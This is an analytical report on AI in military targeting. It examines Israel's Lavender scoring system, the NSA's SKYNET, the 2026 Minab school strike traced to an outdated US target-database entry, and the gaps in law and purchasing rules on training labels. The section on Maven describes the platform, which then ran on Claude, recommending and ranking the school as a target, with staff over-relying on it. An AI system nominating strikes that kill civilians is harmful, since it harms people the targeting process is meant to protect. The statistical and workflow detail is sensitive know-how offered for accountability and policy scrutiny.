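Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with evidence from outside the six officers' accounts. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks the results and applies a threshold. He said that the military first used it in May 2021 and that people make the final decisions. Israeli media had reported the lecture at the time. The lecture is good evidence that the unit had built a tool for scoring people but weaker evidence that the tool was Lavender, and it does not show how officers used the tool after October 2023.

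In the dispute about human review, by contrast, both accounts could be accurate. The IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. A directive can require an independent examination of every target even where officers have 20 seconds for each. Logs showing how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected could settle the question.

Later analyses have clarified the dispute without fully resolving it. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and risked leading its forces to violate the laws of war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence research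 institute RUSI, judged that the evidence suggested speed had mattered more than accuracy, but cautioned that outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims without access to the systems.

### Right 90 per cent of the time, by which definition?

The most quoted figure about Lavender, its 10 per cent error rate, depends on what the people checking the sample counted as correct. +972 Magazine reports in one passage that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the remaining 10 per cent were not members of Hamas's military wing. These are different standards, because Hamas also governed Gaza, and the police officers, clerks and civil defence workers it employed could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing.

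Suppose reviewers checked 300 people and marked 270 as correct, accepting any affiliation. If 60 of the 270 were civil employees, only 210 of the 300 belonged to the military wing. The error rate would be 30 per cent if only members of the military wing counted as correct, even though the reviewers had applied their own definition without mistakes. If they used the same loose definition as the training team, their check could not have revealed the problem. The testimony does not show which definition they applied.

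The sample size is a smaller concern, since 270 correct out of 300 gives a statistical margin of about three percentage points either way. But the result applies only to the threshold and definition in use when the staff drew the sample. If officers later lowered the threshold, as B. described, they added people with lower ratings, who were probably misidentified more often. The figure also doesn't measure how many members Lavender missed, since the staff sampled only people it had selected.

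Even if the strict reading is right and nothing changed afterwards, 10 per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people.

### What happens when civil employees count as fighters

Another invented example shows how the definition of a positive affects the result. A population of 100,000 adults includes 2,000 fighters and 1,000 civil employees of the organisation they fight for. One team labels only the fighters as positive, and another also includes the civil employees. Under either definition, a model finds 90 per cent of the people who count as positive and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

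| | Only fighters labelled positive | Civil employees labelled positive too |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Civil employees flagged | 10 | 900 |
| Other people flagged | 970 | 970 |
| Total flagged | 2,780 | 3,670 |
| Correct according to the labels | 65% | 74% |
| Actually fighters | 65% | 49% |

Fewer than half of the people the second model flags are fighters. It finds no additional fighters and flags 90 times as many civil employees as the first model, but it looks better in a test because 74 per cent of the people it flags match the labels.

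In the first column, the model has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent but still flags 980 people who are not fighters, because fighters are only 2 per cent of the population. The share of flagged people who are fighters depends on this base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the group sought. If there were 1,000 fighters instead of 2,000, the same model would flag 900 fighters and 990 other people, so more than half of those flagged would be civilians.

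Lowering the threshold makes this worse. Suppose that on a day with too few targets, officers choose a setting that finds 95 per cent of the fighters but wrongly flags 3 per cent of everyone else. The strictly trained model would then flag 100 more fighters and 1,960 more people who are not fighters. The share of fighters among those flagged would fall from 65 to 39 per cent.

Checking each target's sex would help a little. If half of the 980 people wrongly flagged at the original threshold were women, the check would remove those 490 and raise the share of fighters to 79 per cent. The other 490 would be civilian men, who cannot be distinguished from fighters by sex.

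### Learning from a few known members

The example assumes that the people training the model know who all the fighters are. If they did, they would have little need for a model. In practice they have a short list of known fighters and know little about the rest of a large population. Engineers call this learning from positive and unlabelled data. The simplest approach treats everyone not on the list as a civilian, although some of them are unidentified fighters.

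If 200 of the 2,000 fighters are known, the other 1,800 are mislabelled as civilians, so b in the formula for label noise is 0.90. No civilian is mislabelled, so a is zero. The learned score is therefore 0.10 times the true probability. Even someone certain to be a fighter would score only about 0.10, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag nobody. The ranking is still correct, though, so engineers can sort people by score and choose a cutoff, which may then depend on how many targets commanders want.

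This works only if the known members are a representative sample of all members. They seldom are, because intelligence agencies know most about the people they have chosen to watch. B. told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and so did not know who they were. Unless its engineers had another source of examples, Lavender could identify junior members only by their resemblance to people who may have been more senior or better known.

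An older American case shows how thin the evidence can be. In 2015 The Intercept published 2012 slides about SKYNET, a US National Security Agency project to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. The slides describe an analysis of about 55 million people's records that used seven known couriers as examples. The software rated people on their travel patterns, calling habits and changes of phone. The person it rated highest was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work involved travelling to meet militants. The slides listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied.

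The slides reported that one version of the model wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of people when set to miss half of the couriers. Among 55 million people, that is about 99,000. If Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers and the model found 500, only about one flagged person in 200 would be a courier. A version trained on more examples reportedly cut the false alarm rate to 0.008 per cent, or about 4,400 people. On the same assumption, about one flagged person in ten would be a courier. Seven known couriers are also far too few to measure how many the model misses. If a model found four of the seven, the share of all couriers it would find could be anywhere from under 20 to about 90 per cent.

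The slides don't show that anyone launched a strike because of a SKYNET score. Zaidan's high ranking may have been useful to the agency, since someone who meets militants could lead it to them. The danger would be in concluding that someone is a courier because he moves like one, and the slides' description of Zaidan shows how easily that can happen.

### Should armed forces score people at all?

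One response to Lavender and SKYNET is that armed forces should not score people for targeting, however good the model. A person becomes a lawful target by having a fighting role or taking a direct part in hostilities, not by resembling someone else. The errors also fall mainly on particular groups, such as militants' relatives, police officers, journalists, and people with second-hand phones. These people cannot contest a rating they don't know about, and avoiding suspicion might require giving up their family or their job. A more accurate model also would not remove the temptation to lower the threshold when commanders demand more targets.

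The usual reply is that such scores only direct analysts' attention. Analysts need a starting point, and without a score it might be a rumour or a shared surname. B. said he had more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A score could even protect a suspect, if it led an analyst to look closely and find that the person was a rescue worker.

B.'s comparison of Lavender with a grieving soldier leaves out the process that the scores replaced. In earlier wars, according to the Guardian's sources, staff discussed each decision to target someone, and a legal adviser signed off on it. +972 Magazine reports that these target lists contained only a few dozen senior figures. Without automation, the army could not have listed 37,000 people so quickly, and most of them would probably not have become individual targets.

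Whether a score serves only as a lead depends on how thoroughly analysts then investigate each person. Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work, but at an hour each it would take a hundred analysts a month of twelve-hour days. An army that wants to use scores only as leads has to set the threshold by how many people its analysts can properly investigate, and the analysts need evidence that did not go into the score.

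The analysts' rejections would show whether this was happening. In the invented example, careful reviewers would reject about 35 per cent of the people the strictly trained model flagged and about half of those the loosely trained one flagged. If an army checks a sample and finds that 10 per cent of the people on a list don't belong there, but its reviewers reject only 2 per cent, the review is missing at least four out of five of the errors.

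## Target databases and labels that go out of date

A database entry about a building stays the same until somebody changes it, whereas a model recalculates its scores whenever it receives new data. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and unnamed American officials say the US target database still listed it as a military site.

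### How a site gets its label

The United States keeps its records of foreign military sites in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) manages. Bloomberg reviewed the Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 and reported in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times) that the doctrine describes MIDB as the authoritative source for all target lists and no-strike lists.

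Each potential target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and one agency is responsible for updating the information under it, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Analysts use satellite images, intercepted communications and human sources to work out what a site is used for, and often enter the result by hand.

The analyst who notices that a site has changed may not work for the agency responsible for its database entry, and the correction then depends on the information reaching the right office. A person familiar with targeting told The Washington Post that responsibility for the Minab site's entry probably lay with either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East.

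A no-strike entry marks a site such as a hospital, school or mosque as protected, so that planners keep it off target lists. The law protects such a site even if nobody has recorded it. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date. He said work on updating it stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026).

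Target entries also went out of date. In the mid-2010s, some records for places where American forces had little experience, such as Syria, were 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update critical information on several thousand targets there. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress in *Defense Intelligence* that MIDB was "unable to meet current needs".

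### The replacement, MARS

In 2018, the DIA began developing the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS) to replace MIDB. MARS is meant to combine more kinds of data and automate routine work. FedTech (2019) reported that MIDB did not let several partners work on one problem at the same time, and quoted the DIA's director comparing MARS to a scouting report that his agency would update every day. GAO described policy, technical and operational risks to the programme and called for a better plan to involve the people who supply and use the intelligence.

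In 2023 the DIA expected MARS to be fully operational in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2023). The date later moved to early 2026, when MIDB was due to retire (Defense Daily, *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*). Both systems are now in use, and MIDB is still the authority under the April doctrine. MIDB is difficult to replace because hundreds of other applications depend on its data (OODA Loop).

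Moving entries to a new database does not correct them. The DIA's director said in 2023 that MARS "takes everything that's in MIDB" and adds newer tools (ExecutiveGov, 2023). That would include any entry that gives the wrong function for a building. Straight Arrow News, summarising a CNN investigation, names both MIDB and MARS as sources of the outdated intelligence behind the war's first strikes.

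### From naval base to school

**2013 to 2018.** Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound. The Washington Post's analysis found that a wall separated them starting in 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. Bloomberg's analysis, in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), found that the work was finished in 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website, as Reuters reported in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Anyone can check this evidence, but the next three steps rest on accounts from unnamed people familiar with the targeting or the Pentagon's investigation.

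In 2019, an analyst studying possible future targets noticed changes at the site and recorded a remark in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB. The remark never reached commanders. Accounts differ on how explicit the analyst was. Bloomberg's sources mention remarks about changes to the site, while an official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. Someone would have had to interpret a note about a new wall, but a note calling the building a school should have been enough to take it off the target list.

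After 2019, analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. Old imagery may not fully explain this. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery, according to the Los Angeles Times. An image from 2019 should have shown the wall and the entrances, and probably the playground.

In early 2026, the Pentagon's targeting platform displayed warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed checking. Senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, three people told CNN, and two of them said the reason was "expediency". Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, according to Aydogan (2026), who also summarises CNN's report. This order made sense for keeping coordinates current, since launchers move, but a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same. Neither summary quotes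 a warning attached to the school's own entry.

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school and its grounds, according to Bloomberg's sources, though the Associated Press could not verify how many munitions struck it. Staff had been phoning parents to collect their children because bombs were falling on Tehran. CNN's sources said Centcom had worked out the strike's coordinates from outdated DIA intelligence, according to Air Force Times.

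### Who fired, how many died and what the record said

The evidence points to the United States, though it has not publicly accepted responsibility and President Trump has said, "I don't think it was us." Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for The Washington Post said it appeared to show a Tomahawk hitting a building near the school, and Iran is not among the few countries that have Tomahawks. Two officials also told the Intercept for *Pentagon Report* (2026) that the United States was responsible according to the military's preliminary findings.

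An Air Force general from outside Centcom led the full investigation, which went to the command for review in April. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. Until it does, outsiders cannot check the officials' accounts against the evidence the investigators collected.

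Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, gives the Minab prosecutor's breakdown, which includes 26 teachers, seven parents and a teacher's unborn child. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead.

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
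| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| Iranian state media, as cited in March | At least 175 | No figure given |
| Iranian state media, as cited in July | 182 | 168 |

The highest figure may come from mistaking the total number of dead for the number of children killed. Soon after the strike, Iranian state media put the total number of dead at 168, according to the Associated Press, but some later reports give 168 as the number of children killed and add 14 teachers.

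Reports also conflict over how the database labelled the site. Bloomberg's sources say it was listed as a "naval facility", while one person told The Washington Post in March that it was listed as a factory. A second person told the Post that an arms depot in the same area was a target, but did not know whether the attackers had confused the two. The label "naval facility" would have been correct once, while "factory" may have been wrong from the start. If the attackers meant to hit the depot, its entry may have been correct, and the mistake would resemble the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The naval version has the best support, because it fits the building's history and comes from people familiar with the later investigation.

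### Maven's part in the strike

The site was entered into Maven under its old classification, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day, people involved in the investigation told Bloomberg. The Washington Post reported that Maven, which then used Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such lists, but before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to minutes.

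According to the same officials, some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned. It could have ranked a school as a target while working as designed, because the entry it received described a naval facility.

Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract provides. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These functions have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. The check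 that staff expected was therefore technically possible, at least by then, but nobody has shown that Palantir had agreed to provide it before the war.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported that the fault lay with the people who maintain target lists, and argued that AI would probably not have made the same mistake. Later reporting supports the first point, but adds that staff relied on the software for a check it may never have been meant to do. The second point is harder to accept because, by Albergotti's own account, people review planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and request a software comparison of old and new images only if something looks wrong. Such a comparison might well have detected the wall, but reviewers with an old image and a matching label would have had little reason to request one.

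### Whether the attackers did everything feasible

The legality of a mistaken attack on a school depends on whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target. Janina Dill, an expert on the laws of war at Oxford, told The New York Times (2026) that failing to verify a target's status could violate international law. If planners had known that the building was normally a school, any doubt about its use would have counted in favour of protecting it.

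In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed in this duty and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission is not a court, and Zee News reported that the White House rejected its findings. Amnesty International also called the strike unlawful, and said Iran should move civilians away from military sites where feasible.

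Several simple checks seem to have been available, such as taking a new satellite image or searching for the site online. The best defence for skipping them is that analysts had thousands of entries to maintain and planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. This defence is weaker for a building at a fixed address than for a launcher that may soon move, especially since the United States chose when the war would begin.

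A commander's individual responsibility depends on what he knew or could have found out. If the 2019 remark never reached him, it is stronger evidence of a badly organised system than of his carelessness. The reported warnings are more damaging, because they would mean commanders knew some records might be wrong and attacked without checking them.

### How an old record could become a training error

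This could have happened without anyone mislabelling the Minab site. If the naval account is right, the label was correct when an analyst entered it, and a test of inter-annotator agreement at that time would have found no problem. An audit of Maven's image detectors would not have found one either, because the strike did not depend on a detector recognising the building.

The old entry also did not have to pass a score threshold before it reached the planners. But an analyst could have corrected it in minutes, whereas engineers who find wrong labels in a training set have to correct the data and retrain the model.

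A database error can become a training error if engineers use the entries to label images. This is tempting because the database already holds the coordinates and functions of thousands of sites. A program could cut out the satellite image at each location and attach the recorded function without any annotator checking it. An image of the Minab playground would then enter the training set labelled "naval facility". There is no public evidence that the Pentagon labels images this way.

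Suppose the training set contains 100 walled compounds with play markings. All of them are schools, but 40 occupy former bases and the database still lists them as military. By the label-noise formula given earlier, a model would score similar compounds at about 0.40 for "military", although none of them is military. The outdated entries for 40 schools would therefore raise the scores of schools that were never in the database.

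If the model then gave the Minab school a high military score, an analyst might take the score as independent support for the mistaken entry, even though both came from the same old record. Engineers could reduce this risk by using only images taken around the time someone last verified the site's function. They would also need test labels from another source.

### Which remedies would have stopped the strike

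Linked databases could have interrupted the sequence earliest, in 2019. According to Bloomberg, at least two tools in which analysts record remarks on imagery have not been connected to the targeting database. The April doctrine calls for shared data instead of local databases but acknowledges that no single system has emerged. A link alone would not be enough, because remarks can go unread in a shared system too. Each remark would also have to create a task for the agency responsible for the entry and mark the entry as disputed until the agency answered. Some remarks will be wrong, so an analyst who makes a remark should not be able to delete the target alone.

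Review dates would have made a difference after 2019, when reviewers left the entry unchanged, or in early 2026, when commanders reportedly set warnings aside. The targeting platform already displayed warnings, so another reminder would probably have achieved little. A stricter rule would block an entry from any strike list once its review date had passed, unless a named commander approved an exception in writing. The entry should also show the date of the newest evidence, because otherwise someone could renew it in 2025 after looking at a picture from 2013, and it would appear up to date.

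Such a rule would delay operations only modestly when the targets are fixed and the attacker chooses when the war starts. Updating several thousand North Korean targets took more than a year, which is too long to wait in an emergency, but commanders need to check only the sites they plan to attack. If each site took an hour, 50 analysts with recent images could recheck 1,000 sites in about two and a half working days.

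**Automatic checks against public maps** could have caught the mistake at any time after the school appeared online, even the night before the strike. Bloomberg reported that in June the Pentagon introduced a similar project using AI agents. Such checks are easy to repeat and do not depend on a reviewer becoming suspicious. But public maps miss many buildings, particularly in poor or closed countries, and an enemy could list a barracks as a school. If a map shows a civilian site at the target, someone should therefore investigate before the strike, but the lack of a civilian listing should not count as evidence that the site is military.

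**Mandatory vetting** would take place after planners assemble a target list and before a commander approves it. Officials would examine new images and any disagreement about what a target is. The doctrine calls vetting an "optional process", though a former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a campaign. Centcom did vet targets before the war, according to Bloomberg, so making the step compulsory might have changed little. The rules would also need to specify the minimum evidence, such as a recent image and a search of every tool that holds remarks on the site.

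Civilian-harm staff could have raised concerns during planning. The Biden administration expanded these teams after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Hegseth later cut them by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten members to one. Straight Arrow News reported that Centcom later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, both because of the cuts and because officials had decided not to involve the team in planning.

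Restoring the posts would therefore help only if planners also had to consult the people in them. At an hour per site, one adviser would need 25 working weeks to review 1,000 targets, and a team of ten would need two and a half weeks. Officials told Bloomberg that it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the school. But the team's work includes mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, and such a map would have had to include the playground.

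Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that AI which only copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error, and that armed forces don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

Blocking entries without recent evidence looks like the most reliable of these measures, because it works even if no analyst notices a change and no public map shows one. The block has to apply to copies too, because correcting an entry in MIDB does not protect the building until staff also correct any copies already loaded into Maven or a local target list. Software could compare the label in each strike plan with the current database entry just before approval, and hold the target if the two differ.

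## What law, policy and contracts require of labels

An armed force can drop checks like these at will unless a law, policy or contract requires them. Few rules for military AI mention labels. Most deal with the finished weapon, data security or the human operator's role. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on labelling, but they do not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

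### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The article doesn't mention data or software, and each state decides how to conduct its reviews and whether to publish anything about them.

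A detector or a database may fall outside an Article 36 review. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, a global commission on military AI launched by the Dutch foreign ministry, applies Article 36 to AI systems that are means or methods of warfare. A missile that selects its own target clearly qualifies. A detector that draws boxes on an analyst's screen may not, and a database of sites is even less likely to, although either can determine what a missile hits. A state could still choose to review both, since how it selects targets can reasonably be considered part of its method of warfare.

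Even when lawyers review a system, their usual questions may not lead them to examine its labels. They ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether its users can direct it at a specific military target, and whether it does severe and lasting environmental damage. A missile guided by a detector can pass the second test because it reliably hits what it is aimed at. But what it is aimed at depends partly on whether the class "military vehicle" includes covered pickups, and a lawyer who reads only the accuracy reports would not learn that.

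Retraining can also change what a label covers after lawyers have approved the system. Suppose they approve a detector whose guidelines limit "military vehicle" to tanks, armoured carriers and launchers. The test set contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 meet this definition and 80 are covered pickups in convoy. Six months later the dataset team extends the class to those pickups, relabels the training and test sets, and retrains the model. If each version matches its own test labels perfectly, both score 100 per cent, but the first classifies 50 vehicles as military and the second classifies 130. The product's name, interface and accuracy figure stay the same, so nothing prompts a new review.

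GC REAIM recommends legal audits after a system enters service and repeated validation after significant updates. Reviewing every version in full would be impractical. If engineers retrain a model every week and a review takes six weeks, they will have released six more versions by the time the lawyers finish.

A more workable rule would require a lawyer to review any change to the definition of a class that could lead to an attack before the model is released. New images labelled under the old definition would need only testing. Because a definition can drift without anyone editing it, testers would need to run the old and new models on the same images and explain every group of objects whose label had changed. In the example, this comparison would reveal the 80 pickups.

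### What a reviewer would need to see

| Record | Question for the reviewer | What it might reveal about covered pickups |
|---|---|---|
| Label schema | Does any class contain a legal judgement? | There is a class for "military vehicle" but none for "truck with covered load" |
| Annotation guidelines | What evidence does each label require? | A tarpaulin and a convoy are enough for "military vehicle" |
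| Disagreement records | Which cases divided the annotators, and who settled them? | Half chose "truck", and a default setting recorded "military vehicle" |
| Change log | Who changed a definition, when and why, and which models use it? | Someone added the rule for one valley and never withdrew it |
| Test set | Who labelled it, from what evidence, and where were the images taken? | Nobody checked what any of the pickups was carrying |

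The reviewer also needs a statement of the system's purpose, since that determines how broad a definition can safely be. A lawyer can judge the schema and guidelines without technical training, but will probably need an engineer's help with the disagreement records and the test set.

Civilian developers already record some of this information in two formats. A model card summarises a model's performance, limits and intended uses. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, how its makers collected and labelled it, and what biases they know of. GC REAIM considers both useful but insufficient for military systems, which must work with classified data and withstand deliberate deception. Commanders would also need qualified staff to explain these documents to them.

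The commission also wants armed forces to keep audit trails that record the training and validation datasets, the model's settings and the points at which people intervened. Such a trail would need to include the version of the labelling guidelines used. Otherwise an investigator could identify the images behind a mistaken detection but not the rule the annotators had followed.

### American directives, principles and strategy

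The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires weapon systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

Two of the directive's provisions are indirectly relevant to labels, but neither determines who may define a class. One calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and the other requires new testing when machine learning changes how a system operates. The directive covers weapon systems, so most of it probably does not apply to a platform such as Maven, which recommends targets to people.

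The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply more widely. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and traceability includes auditable methods, data sources and documentation. An official who took traceability seriously would keep the annotation guidelines and a log of changes to them. But a programme could claim to comply by recording only where its images came from, because the principle sets no minimum.

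The department's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first and requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". The phrase covers the department's use of a supplier's model. If similar wording entered labelling contracts, a company that had labelled trucks for a traffic count would have little ground to object if the department used the same labels to train a tool for nominating targets. The purpose of each definition would then need to be recorded with the data, because the contract would no longer limit the labels to that purpose.

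The defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to form a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. That framework would be a natural place to set minimum rules for labels. The need for such rules predates the act. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper by Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément for the Canadian policy institute CIGI, compared the military data strategies of Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. All four addressed security, access and trust, but even the two most recent, the American and Dutch strategies of 2023, acknowledged that policies on practices such as labelling still had to be written.

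### Testing the purchasing rules on an invented programme

General principles affect a programme only if they reach the documents its managers have to write. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, June 2026) examines whether they do. It covers the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software, and about 20 related policies and guidance documents.

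They invented two programmes and followed both through the planning phase. One, "Targeting AI", combines images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. The other, a control, plans fuel-efficient flights without machine learning. If the rules were too vague for both programmes, the problem would be with the pathway in general, but if they were too vague only for Targeting AI, the problem would be with how the rules treat AI.

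One of the researchers judged whether the rules gave the programme explicit, partial or no support on each of five concerns. Support was explicit if the rules contained a direct requirement, a named role or a clear trigger for a decision, and partial if a relevant document existed but was not detailed enough for different offices to apply it consistently.

| Concern | Support for Targeting AI | Main gap |
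|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum content for provenance, labelling quality or versioning |
| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific advice is in supplementary guidance that an office may overlook |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking datasets, models and releases |
| Maintenance after fielding | Partial | No standard triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
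| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review point |

The rules protect data well. A programme must plan how to keep sensitive information from being stolen, decide early which rights it needs to use and modify what it buys, and write a data strategy. But Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement for these plans to state where training data came from, how good the labels must be or how the programme will track dataset versions. An office could therefore meet every requirement that the study identified with a badly labelled dataset.

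The flight planner's weather and airspace data already have official owners who keep them up to date, so it did not have this problem. Training labels have no such owner unless the programme appoints one. Lugo and Davis warn that without clear responsibility for labels and their documentation, retraining may become infeasible. A programme might have the right to use every label but be unable to produce more of the same kind because the contractor kept the guidelines.

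The gap in traceability makes mistakes harder to investigate. If nobody has recorded which dataset produced which release, the office may not be able to tell whether a wrong target came from poisoned data, a compromised model or a software flaw, or which earlier version is safe to restore. Because the rules set no triggers for renewed approval, a team might treat a substantially different model as a routine software update. The changed definition of "military vehicle" could then reach operators without a new approval.

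The study is limited to fictional programmes, to planning, and to the rules as they stood in November 2025. Only one author had experience of defence purchasing, so he coded everything alone and there is no measure of agreement between coders. A real office may fill the gaps in its own contracts. Some ratings could also be too generous. Part of the credit for maintenance rests on M-25-22, a White House budget office memo about buying AI that exempts national security systems, which would normally include a targeting system.

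Lugo and Davis propose a separate track for AI within the existing pathway, with an "AI Data Annex" that states what a programme expects of its training and test data. A useful annex would require the contractor to deliver the labelling guidelines, each annotator's original answers and the history of changes along with the finished dataset. It would also name the person allowed to change the label schema, which the public notices for the Sequoia contract do not do.

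### NATO and the European Union

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised its AI strategy in 2024. The principles include traceability and the reduction of bias but, like the American ones, are too general to settle a dispute over a label class. NATO's APP-6 standard for map symbols is much more exact. It gives allied forces common markings for objects that are friendly, neutral, suspect, hostile or unknown. Allies can therefore agree on a vocabulary when they need one, including terms for uncertain cases. But the standard covers only how objects are displayed on a map, so annotators in two countries could still require different evidence before labelling an object "hostile".

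The EU AI Act is much more specific. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires suitable practices for preparing data, including annotation and labelling. Developers must also state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". For a class called "military vehicle", they would have to state whether the label describes the vehicle's construction, its owner or its load. They must also examine their data for bias and gaps.

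These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, after a postponement that The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They exclude systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. CIGI notes that this exclusion depends on use. If an army lends its vehicle detector to a civilian agency after a flood, that use can bring the system under the act, even if it is temporary. A developer who expects to serve both military and civilian customers therefore has a reason to document its labels from the start, but one with only military customers does not, unless they ask for the same documents.

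### What the international proposals would change

CIGI treats labelling as one of the practices that governments need to cover, and suggests a dozen questions for tracing a dataset, including where the data came from, who collected them and why, who processed them and how, and who owns them. A thorough answer to the question about processing would identify the annotators and their methods, but none of the questions is about who wrote the categories. A dataset could therefore have a complete history of collection, storage and sale that doesn't show where a category such as "military-age male" came from.

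The paper is stronger on contracts. It recommends guidance on what governments should demand from suppliers so that data do not become "locked in" with one company. It also suggests putting a senior official in charge of data for AI, and raises the question of whether anyone will clean and label data properly when forces are under pressure in an operation. This matters most for units that retrain models near the front, where the person who labels a truck may also need the result within the hour.

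GC REAIM addresses labels through its audit trails, its discussion of datasheets and its call for data quality standards. It also says that weapons reviews alone may be insufficient because companies now do so much of the development, and it encourages governments to make suppliers show early on that they have reduced the risks. No state has to follow these recommendations, and some of them overlook labels. For example, the commission suggests 11 kinds of information for a shared database of military AI, including a tool's intended uses, known risks, design and testing, but has no separate entry for training data or definitions.

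The commission also wants an international network of experts to maintain a repository of AI concepts and definitions. This would help diplomats who use "autonomous" in different senses. Annotators could not use it to decide whom to label a combatant unless governments extended it from AI policy terms to the classes that their systems output.

The UN talks could produce binding rules, but only on a narrower subject, lethal autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on these weapons, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They left the group to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year. The ICRC regretted that the group had no clear mandate to negotiate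 one. The month before, 163 states had called for such a mandate in a General Assembly committee.

An earlier draft from these talks, dated May 2025, would have states review autonomous weapons for compliance with international law. GC REAIM quotes it as covering their "study, development, acquisition, or adoption". This wording closely follows Article 36 and would leave reviewers with the same difficulty over labels. According to A News, the ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, which would affect labels more directly. Under such a ban, no weapon could attack someone because its software had classified him as a combatant. The ban would not affect a system that showed the same label to an officer, because the officer would decide whether to attack.

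### Is existing law enough?

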